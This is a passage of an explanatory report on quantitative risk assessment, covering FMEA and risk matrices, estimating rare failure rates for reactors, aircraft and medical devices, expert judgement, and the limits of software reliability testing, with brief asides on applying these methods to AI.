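In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists ISO 14971 as a recognised consensus standard, so a manufacturer can declare that it conforms to it in an application. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality system rule has incorporated ISO 13485, a quality management standard that requires manufacturers to manage risk while they develop and make a device. The rule doesn't make ISO 14971 compulsory, but ISO notes that applying ISO 14971 can fulfil some of the risk-related requirements of ISO 13485.

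### Two teams, two lists of failures

Research on FMEA suggests that competent people may reach different results even when they use the same method, which makes the free choice of method matter more. Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber (2009), in *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, had two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Fewer than a fifth of the failures the teams identified appeared on both lists, and their scores and priorities also differed.

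In a 2012 follow-up study, the same researchers compared the teams' results with the trust's incident reports. Neither team had listed missed doses, the failure staff reported most often.

Shebl and colleagues also objected to multiplying the scores. The scores only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. A failure that could kill a patient might score 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, which gives 40. A milder failure that scores 4 on all three gets 64, so a team that follows the ranking would deal with it first.

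The evidence is limited because it comes from two teams and a hospital process, whereas a manufacturer usually knows its product in more detail and can test it. Defenders of FMEA also reply that its main value is in getting people from different professions to work through a process together, and Shebl and colleagues agree that it helps with this. Combining the two teams' lists would have covered more failures than either list alone, but ISO 14971 doesn't require a second team or an outside peer review like the one for reactor models. In the EU, an independent certification body examines the manufacturer's documentation for higher-risk devices but doesn't normally repeat the analysis.

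### Ranking errors in risk matrices

Many manufacturers evaluate risks with a risk matrix, a grid that plots probability against severity. Van Vroonhoven's example has five levels of probability, from "improbable" to "frequent", and four of severity, from "minor" to "fatal". The colour of each cell shows whether a risk is negligible, needs further investigation or is unacceptable.

Louis Anthony Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a matrix might measure probability and damage on scales from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a risk "low" if both values are low, "medium" if one is high, and "high" if both are. A risk with probability 0.6 and damage 0.1 is then rated medium, while a risk with 0.4 for both is rated low, even though its expected damage is larger (0.16 compared with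 0.06).

| Risk | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Risk B is over 50% larger than risk A but gets the lower rating. The problem extends beyond the edges of the cells. Among risks whose probability and damage add up to 0.75, every "medium" risk has a product below 0.125 and every "low" risk has a product of at least 0.125, so the grid gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, where more damaging events are less likely, as is often true of accidents.

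Finer grids reduce errors, but they still group unequal risks together. If one row covers probabilities from one in a million to one in 100,000, the pump's original overdose risk gets the same rating as an equally severe risk that is one fifth as likely. Colour ratings also can't be added, so a matrix doesn't show whether 40 individually acceptable risks are acceptable together.

Van Vroonhoven accepts part of this criticism. He considers a matrix useful mainly where no standard or regulation supplies a specific solution, and insists that a matrix alone can't serve as the criteria for acceptable risk. EU law also makes ranking errors less serious, because manufacturers must reduce every risk as far as possible, whatever its colour in the matrix. The ISO committee allowed estimates in words because good numerical data are often unavailable, particularly for entirely new devices and for security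 risks, and a precise figure could then mislead.

That is a reason not to demand numbers everywhere, but it doesn't justify using a matrix when numbers exist. A manufacturer that defines "remote" as between one in a million and one in 100,000 already has a numerical range. It could use that range to report between 2 and 20 injuries in two million treatments, which would give a reviewer more information than the colour of a matrix cell.

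## Estimating failure frequencies from records and from experts

The worked examples so far used invented figures, such as a 2% chance that a diesel generator fails when a reactor needs it. An analyst assessing a real reactor has to find the actual figures. Generators fail often enough for analysts to count the failures, but severe earthquakes, operators' mistakes in an emergency and core damage are too rare for that, so analysts estimate their frequencies from near misses, simulators and expert judgement.

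### Where the counts come from

US reactor owners must send the NRC an event report when, for example, a safety system can't do its job. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) notes that owners don't usually file one when a single train fails in a system that has several. A count of generator failures taken from these reports alone would therefore miss many. Owners also report equipment failures to an industry database, along with estimates of how often each component started and how long it ran.

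Airlines log every flight, so they know the hours flown almost exactly. They are less sure of the number of failures, because mechanics often replace a suspect part to get an aircraft back into service, and many of those parts later pass workshop tests.

Device manufacturers have the opposite difficulty, because they know how many complaints they have received but often not how many times their devices were used. Suppose a manufacturer has 5,000 infusion pumps in hospitals and receives ten complaints of overdoses in a year. If each pump gives between 100 and 400 treatments a year, the reported rate is between 5 and 20 overdoses per million treatments. If hospitals report only one overdose in ten, the true rate is between 50 and 200 per million. The possible rates therefore differ by a factor of 40. For much the same reasons, the FDA warns against calculating rates from its public database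 of device reports.

A usable failure record needs a known number of exposures, complete reporting of failures, similar items and stable conditions. The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021), which analyses a 2020 storm at the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa, illustrates the last two requirements. The analysis required failure rates for FLEX equipment, the portable generators and pumps that US plants keep for emergencies, but the NRC's standard models used the rates for permanently installed equipment. A review of preliminary data suggested that the portable generators failed to start 3 to 10 times as often as permanent ones, and the portable pumps at least 8 times as often.

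The analysts also needed the probability that a relief valve would stick open. A more recent estimate drew on a larger record, but it came from tests that don't check whether the valve closes again after steam has passed through it. The analysts therefore kept an older figure of 9.6%, although it may be too pessimistic.

Lists of AI incidents usually fall short on several of these points. They rarely give the number of uses, people report incidents unevenly, and providers replace their models every few months.

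### No failures in 1,000 demands

Suppose a valve has opened on all of 1,000 demands. Dividing failures by demands gives zero, which nobody should put into a fault tree. Analysts commonly use the Jeffreys prior instead, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. It adds half a failure and one demand to the record:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ (1,000 + 1) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴.

This estimate is the mean of a probability distribution whose 95th percentile is about 1.9 × 10⁻³. The extra half failure is a convention, chosen to give the data as much influence on the estimate as possible.

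The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure probability without a prior. If the valve fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, or 3 divided by the number of demands. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

The rule also gives the length of failure-free record needed to show that a failure rate is below a limit. Showing that the valve fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and showing that an aircraft meets it would take three billion hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 90 million hours in 30 years, so about 33 such fleets would have to fly without a failure. Aircraft manufacturers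 therefore can't show that they meet the limit by counting failures, and have to calculate the frequency of the failure condition from the failure rates of parts.

### Combining industry data with the plant's own

A single plant may test its generators only a few dozen times a year. The NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) shows how to start from industry data and update them with the plant's own. The calculation assumes that every demand has the same probability of failure and that one outcome doesn't affect the next.

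Say that generators across the industry fail on 2% of demands, and that the analyst gives this figure the weight of 2 failures in 100 demands. The plant has had 1 failure in 150. The updated estimate is

(2 + 1) ÷ (100 + 150) = 1.2%.

The analyst could also trust the industry average less, since this plant may differ from the others. One standard way to do this is to keep the 2% average but give it only as much weight as half a failure in 25 demands. The table shows how each choice affects the power-cut example, in which 5% of generator failures share a cause.

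| Basis of the estimate | Generator fails | Core damage per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry data only | 2.0% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both, industry data weighted as 100 demands | 1.2% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both, industry data weighted as 25 demands | 0.86% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plant data only | 0.67% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With so few demands, the analyst's choice of weight substantially affects the combined estimate. After 10 failures in 1,500 demands, the two combined estimates would differ little, at 0.75% and 0.69%.

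The handbook also has analysts check whether the plant's data conflict with the industry's. If this plant had recorded 10 failures in 150 demands, compared with the 3 expected from the industry average, the formula would return 4.8%. The plant's own rate would be 6.7%, so the formula would make a badly maintained generator look more reliable than it is.

Common-cause failures are much harder to count because a plant may operate for decades without losing both generators to one cause. Analysts therefore collect such events from many plants and judge whether each could have happened at theirs. In the power-cut example, the shared cause accounts for most of the risk but is estimated from the least data.

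### Turning a near miss into a probability

Core damage is even rarer. The NRC studies it through precursors, events that took a plant part of the way to core damage. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis recommended this in 1978. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

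The programme starts from owners' event reports. In 2024 there were 165, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A first screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection of a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for which there was no event report.

For each candidate, the analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of that plant to match the event. They count failed equipment as failed but keep the ordinary failure probability for equipment that worked, because it might not work next time. If a disruption such as a power cut occurred, the analyst sets its probability to 1 and uses the model to calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was broken but was not needed, the analyst calculates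 how much it added to the probability of core damage while it was out of action.

The same method applies to the power-cut example. The probability that both generators fail is 0.00136, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one out of ten cases.

| Event | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid fails, both generators available | 0.00136 × 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Grid fails, one generator out for maintenance | 0.02 × 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
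| One generator dead for 30 days, grid holds | 0.03 × 30/365 × 0.02 × 0.1, less the normal risk | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Same, but the fault may also affect the other generator | 0.03 × 30/365 × 0.068 × 0.1, less the normal risk | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, 0.068 (0.00136 ÷ 0.02) is the chance that the second generator fails given that the first has failed. Treating the fault as possibly shared gives a result more than three times as high as treating it as a single bad part.

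The NRC counts an event as a precursor at 10⁻⁶ or above, although the threshold can be higher for events that shut the reactor down. An event at 10⁻³ or above is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. A second analyst reviews every candidate, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on a precursor.

At Duane Arnold, the storm damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. Both generators started and kept running. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gave a preliminary probability of 1 × 10⁻³, and the final analysis put it at 8 × 10⁻⁴, just below the threshold for a significant precursor.

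The NRC counted 74 precursors, or near misses, from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two power cuts, one of them evidently at Duane Arnold, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. The count is therefore a poor guide to how close the industry came to an accident. One more storm could change the total risk a great deal while barely affecting the count.

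The highest probability of core damage on the NRC's list of significant precursors is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set cables alight, and one of the reactors lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The NRC puts the probability at 0.3 for an event at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, when faulty instruments misled the operators and the steam generators boiled dry. These two events alone give an expected 0.7 core damage accidents in the 1970s. One occurred, at Three Mile Island, but the list omits it because it was more than a near miss.

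A precursor analysis depends on the plant's risk model for all the steps that didn't happen, so it misses any pathway the model leaves out. Most of the NRC's plant models still omit fires and floods that start inside the plant. The programme also excludes security-related events. An AI provider could analyse a foiled misuse attempt the same way, but it would first need a model of the remaining steps, with figures for each.

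### Estimating human error

Reactor analysts estimate the probability of operator error with human reliability analysis. SPAR-H, a method the NRC uses, starts from an error probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies each by factors for eight influences, such as stress, available time and training.

Take the earlier case of the operator who has to start a diesel generator by hand after an earthquake. The analyst rates the stress as "extreme", which multiplies the probabilities by 5, and the task as moderately complex, which multiplies them by 2:

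(0.01 × 5 × 2) + (0.001 × 5 × 2) = 0.11.

If the analyst had rated the stress as only "high", which carries a factor of 2, the answer would have been 0.044. Many of the starting values used in this field go back to a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, who had measurements for some tasks but relied on their own judgement for many others.

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy ran exercises in which several teams analysed the same system. In one, the teams' first estimates of how often a French reactor's emergency feedwater system would fail differed by more than a factor of ten. Most of the spread disappeared once every team used the same fault tree and the same data, so the disagreement came mainly from how they had modelled the system and which figures they had chosen. In a later exercise on human error, estimates from 15 teams differed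 by orders of magnitude, and teams that used the same method also disagreed widely.

These exercises could show that analysts disagreed but not who was right. Boring, Forester and colleagues stress in *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study* that their study differed by comparing methods with data. Real reactor crews dealt with simulated accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without knowing the outcome. Organisations from ten countries took part. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, reports the results and assesses 14 applications of the methods.

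One accident was a broken tube in a steam generator, where the crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator in time. In the simple version, 1 of 14 crews took too long, compared with 7 of 14 in the version with misleading indications. The analysts' predictions for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some methods greatly underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. The methods were more useful for identifying what would make a task difficult, though not all of them did this well.

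Fourteen crews are too few to test the small probabilities that risk models contain. The NRC study applied the Jeffreys prior to its crew data. For a task that no crew failed, this gives a mean failure probability of 0.5 ÷ 15, or about 3%, with a 95th percentile of about 13%. The results therefore couldn't be used to distinguish a correct prediction of 1 in 1,000 from one that was more than 100 times too low. They could be used to identify larger errors, such as a prediction of 1 in 1,000 for a task that half the crews failed. In a follow-up US study, several teams applied the same method, and their results still varied considerably.

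### Asking experts about earthquakes

A reactor's risk model may need the strength of shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years or even less often, but seismologists have only about a century of instrument readings. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (for the NRC) and EPRI (for the industry) each ran a large study based on expert panels' opinions about earthquakes in the eastern United States. The two studies produced very different results for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, concluded in 1997 that the main cause was how the studies had collected and combined the experts' opinions, more than any disagreement about seismology.

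One expert's model can dominate an average even when it has a small weight. Suppose three models give annual frequencies of dangerous shaking of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and the analyst weights them at 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted mean is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the third model accounts for 63% of it. In the Livermore study, a single expert's model of ground shaking had this kind of effect.

The committee's procedure, also called SSHAC, gives each participant a defined role. Resource experts supply data, and proponents argue for a particular model. Evaluators set aside their own preferences and weigh all the models, and integrators build the combined distribution. A peer review panel follows the work from the start, so it can object while there is still time to make changes.

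There are four levels of effort. At Level 1, a small team works mainly from the literature. At Level 2, it also contacts the people who developed the competing models. Level 3 adds formal workshops where proponents defend their models in front of one another. At Level 4, several evaluators each produce their own distribution, and a facilitator combines them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC had US reactor owners reassess their earthquake hazard, using Level 3 studies or higher.

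The procedure aims for a final distribution that covers the full range of technically defensible interpretations, not for consensus. The report has to explain why the team gave each model its weight and why it rejected others. A reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the hazard.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that, unlike SSHAC, tests how well experts estimate probabilities. Each expert answers about ten questions to which only the organisers know the answers, giving for each a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges miss five times out of ten is overconfident, since someone with accurate ranges would miss that often only about 0.2% of the time. The method then gives more weight to experts whose ranges were both accurate and narrow.

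Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the model. About 70% of the roughly 320 experts scored so badly that a well-calibrated person would have had less than a 5% chance of scoring as low. When Colson and Cooke weighted the experts by their answers to some of the questions and tested the weights on the rest, the weighted combination of judgments did better than a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies.

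Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, found in 2008 that the advantage of weighting experts' answers over taking a simple average was much less clear on questions not used to set the weights. A simple average also requires no test questions. Good ones are hard to find for rare events, because an expert who judges ordinary failure rates well may be no better than others at judging what happens once in 10,000 years. The same difficulty would arise in asking experts about severe harm from AI.

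### WASH-1400 and the accidents that followed

The first full reactor risk assessment, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975, seven months after the Browns Ferry fire. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study. It examined two US reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The executive summary stated that, with 100 reactors operating, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

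Lewis's group reviewed the study in 1978. The group supported the use of event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that their error bounds were greatly understated. Its reasons included thin data and the treatment of common-cause failures. When it was unclear how far two failures depended on each other, WASH-1400 took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For two generators that each fail on 2% of demands, the probability that both fail is 0.0004 if they are independent and 0.02 if they always fail together, which gives a geometric mean of 0.0028. The group saw no good reason to expect the true probability to be at the geometric mean.

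It also found that the executive summary described the report poorly and made the risks look more certain and more acceptable than the analysis justified. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

About ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had been better at identifying what could go wrong than at estimating how often it would. It had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, which earlier safety analysis, focused on large pipe breaks, had tended to neglect.

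People have since compared such estimates with the accident record. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The table shows how likely each number of accidents would be if the WASH-1400 estimate applied to every reactor.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
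| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States only | 1 | About 4,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 18% |
| Worldwide, by site | 3 | About 14,500 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4% |
| Worldwide, by damaged core | 5 | About 14,500 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% |

All three rates are at least four times the estimate, but the strength of this evidence against it depends on how meltdowns are counted. Three cores melted at Fukushima after one tsunami, and the calculation in the last row wrongly treats them as independent. Counting them as one accident fixes this but hides that a shared cause destroyed three reactors, which a risk model should also predict.

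The accident record can cast doubt on very optimistic claims, but it can't distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that WASH-1400 never examined. Operators and regulators changed equipment and training after each accident, so the record partly describes plants that no longer exist. Someone who wanted a higher rate could add older cases of partly melted fuel, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. With one US accident, a 90% confidence interval for the US rate runs from about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻³, which includes WASH-1400's 1975 estimate and rates more than 20 times as high.

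### Counted and judged inputs in one analysis

The Duane Arnold analysis dates from 2021, after more than four decades of work on reactor risk models. The failure rates of its permanent generators and pumps come largely from industry records. The NRC analysts also had to choose or adjust these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portable equipment fails | 3 times the rate of permanent equipment | Analysts' choice, informed by preliminary data |
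| Relief valve sticks open | 0.096 | Older study, preferred to newer test data |
| Share of clogging events that affect both strainers | 12.6% | Past events with environmental causes only |
| Operators fail to bypass a clogged strainer | 0.001 | SPAR-H |
| Operators fail to connect the fire-fighting pump | 0.1 | General screening value, usually pessimistic |
| Operators fail to declare a long blackout when they should | 0.01 | Standard value in the model |

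Some of these rest partly on data, but in each case someone had to decide which data applied or how to adjust them. The multiplier of 3 is at the bottom of the range that the preliminary review found for generators failing to start, and well below the 8 it found for portable pumps. The analysts called the multiplier a key uncertainty. They also changed what counted as success by removing the standard model's assumption that core damage would occur if normal power did not return within 72 hours, even with the portable equipment working. They saw no clear basis for that assumption.

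The portable equipment and the procedures for using it reduced the calculated probability of core damage from nearly 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. That reduction depends mostly on equipment with little operating history and on estimates of what the crew would have done.

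## Treating software and machine-learned components, which have no usual failure rate

The portable generators at Duane Arnold had too short a failure record, but the plant could lengthen it by testing them, because generators break down at a measurable rate. Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input exposes a mistake that has been there since someone wrote or changed the program. Every copy contains the same mistake, so a backup computer running the same program will fail on the same input.

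It is still possible to give software a failure rate, as Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain. The program is either correct or incorrect, but its surroundings supply the inputs in an unpredictable order, so its failures come at unpredictable times. If each input exposes a mistake with probability p, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

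1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A flight control program may handle 10 inputs a second. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹, it could mishandle no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

A program's failure rate depends on where it runs as well as on the program itself. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

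### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Showing with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would require three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand. If the program failed and someone corrected it, the corrected version would need its own evidence.

Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a whole ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Observing that much operation would take over a million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system seldom receives an input, and flight controls receive inputs continuously. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days for a system that gets one input a month and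 32 years for one that gets an input every hour. Someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from debugging, since a program fails less often as they remove its faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

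Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions gets one input in a million wrong and they run once a second. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² an hour. Ruling out the higher rates would take as long a test as the one the engineers wanted to avoid.

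John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if the assumption were true. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never talk to one another, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of those and on no others, each version fails on 0.07% of all inputs. Two versions then fail together on about 49 inputs in a million, 100 times as often as if they were independent.

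Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a long run without failures should lead someone to believe. For an assessor who starts with no view about the program, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours is 50%, and the chance of surviving another million hours is one in a thousand. An assessor who wants to claim much higher reliability must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

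### Numbers for modest targets

Engineers can still measure the reliability of software that has an easier target. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which other writers had attributed to them. The level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence about it and the money available for testing.

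A reactor's protection system is a relatively good candidate because it acts only in an emergency, when it shuts the reactor down. The table assumes that one simulated emergency takes a minute.

| Allowed failures per demand | Demands without a failure, for 95% confidence | Time on one simulator | Time on 1,000 simulators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 weeks | Half an hour |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 57 years | 3 weeks |
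| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 5,700 years | 5.7 years |

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B needed 10⁻⁷, and the proposed UK version of the EPR, a French reactor design, needed 10⁻⁹. They accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. But then other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and whether the program that checks the system's responses is correct. Running more tests on the same simulators would not resolve either doubt.

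Newer methods make better use of the assessor's prior knowledge. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation makes the least favourable assumptions about the rest. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on one another.

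Suppose the evidence justifies 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, but supports no other conclusion about its reliability. The chance that it ever fails dangerously is then at most 10%, close to the 9% chance of a failure at 10⁻⁹ per hour over the life of the 1,000-aircraft fleet described earlier. After a period without failures, the chance of a failure in the next period of the same length is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the assessor who started with no view. So 90% confidence that the program has no dangerous fault would provide much of the assurance that testing can't. That confidence would have to come largely from how the developers built and checked the program, which is the kind of evidence aviation regulators rely on.

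### Aviation sets the rigour of development by severity

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* treats an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or design, as a possible cause of failure but not itself a failure. Fault trees for aircraft systems therefore contain failure rates for hardware but not for coding mistakes. Engineers deal with those mistakes through development assurance, the planned checks that the FAA accepts where exhaustive testing is impossible.

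DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists objectives for each development assurance level, which depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, gives the number of objectives.

| Level | Most severe failure condition | DO-178C objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
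| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The developers write down what the software must do, divide this into detailed requirements, and trace each piece of code back to them. They test the program against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with three conditions has eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are usually enough. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must carry out more of the checks. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how accredited evaluators then examine the evidence at four stages of development, while the aviation authority oversees the evaluators.

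Rapita Systems lists a failure rate beside each level, including 10⁻⁹ for Level A. These rates are limits for the failure condition as a whole, and meeting the 71 objectives doesn't show that the software achieves them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

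EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows a manufacturer to use a method other than the standard if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the particular product.

### When independence allows a lower level

Before applying DO-178C, engineers assign levels to the aircraft's functions, following the industry guide ARP4754B (ED-79B in Europe). For each failure condition, they look for the smallest groups of functions whose errors could together cause it. If an error in one function is enough to cause a catastrophe, that function is Level A.

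If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, the manufacturer can either develop both to Level B, or develop one to Level A and the other to the level its own effects would require, though no lower than C. For example, the main attitude screens and the standby instrument might both qualify for Level B if every display shows the wrong attitude only when both have errors.

The two functions must differ enough in their requirements that one misunderstanding is unlikely to affect both, and their software must be developed separately. If the standby instrument used the same routine for calculating attitude as the main screens, a mistake in that routine could cause the catastrophe by itself, and the routine would have to be Level A. According to *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a presentation at an FAA conference, the revision of the guide then in progress included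 constraints to prevent extreme interpretations of an earlier method.

The rule that treats two Level B functions as equivalent to one at Level A is a convention, and no calculation shows that they are as safe. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separate teams still made some of the same mistakes, which is a reason to keep a minimum level.

The required rigour can also depend on how many people are at risk. In EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a function that could contribute to a catastrophe on a vertical take-off aircraft may need development assurance at Level A, B or C, depending on the aircraft's category. EASA requires no development assurance for mechanical systems that engineers can verify completely. It may require development assurance for a change to an old aircraft that was developed without it, for instance if the change adds new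 technology to a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Medical devices assume that the software will fail

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, applies the ISO 14971 rule for harms whose probability nobody can estimate. Its 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of software failure and to classify the software by the worst injury that could result.

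An amendment in 2015 kept the assumption, now worded as a probability of 1, but changed what the manufacturer classifies. The class now depends on the risk that remains after taking account of safeguards outside the software:

- Class A software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or the outside safeguards make the resulting risk acceptable;
- Class B software leaves an unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious;
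- Class C software leaves an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury.

A software fault in the infusion pump could deliver a fatal dose, so the software is Class C. A mechanical limit on the flow might lower it to Class B or even A, depending on what harm the limited dose could still do. A limit programmed into the same software wouldn't count, because the manufacturer has to assume the software has failed.

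All three classes require written requirements and tests of the complete software. Class B also requires an architecture and checks of the individual parts, and Class C adds a detailed design. The assumption also gives manufacturers a reason to put safeguards in hardware, where they may be able to measure how often those safeguards fail.

### Reactors need a different kind of backup

A reactor's protection system usually has several channels. If they all run the same software, a single fault in it could disable them together. Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to consider such a common-cause failure alongside each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a backup way to perform that function that the same fault is unlikely to affect. Operators also need displays and manual controls that don't depend on the same software.

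The policy was deterministic until May 2023, when the NRC's commissioners expanded it to let applicants also use risk information to justify their protection against such failures. NRC staff issued guidance on the expanded policy in 2024.

A PRA team still has to enter a failure probability for the software, typically a rough one. Suppose a reactor needs an automatic shutdown once a year, a software fault disables every channel on 1 in 10,000 of these occasions, and a backup that uses no software fails on 1 in 100. The reactor then fails to shut down 10⁻⁴ times a year without the backup and 10⁻⁶ times with it. If the software is ten times worse than the team assumed, the figure with the backup rises to 10⁻⁵, which is a tenth of the original estimate without the backup. Having the backup therefore matters more here than getting the software figure right, provided the backup fails independently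 of the software.

A group of mostly European regulators has agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system has a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. While British regulators were reviewing the UK EPR reactor design, its designers added a backup that uses no computers.

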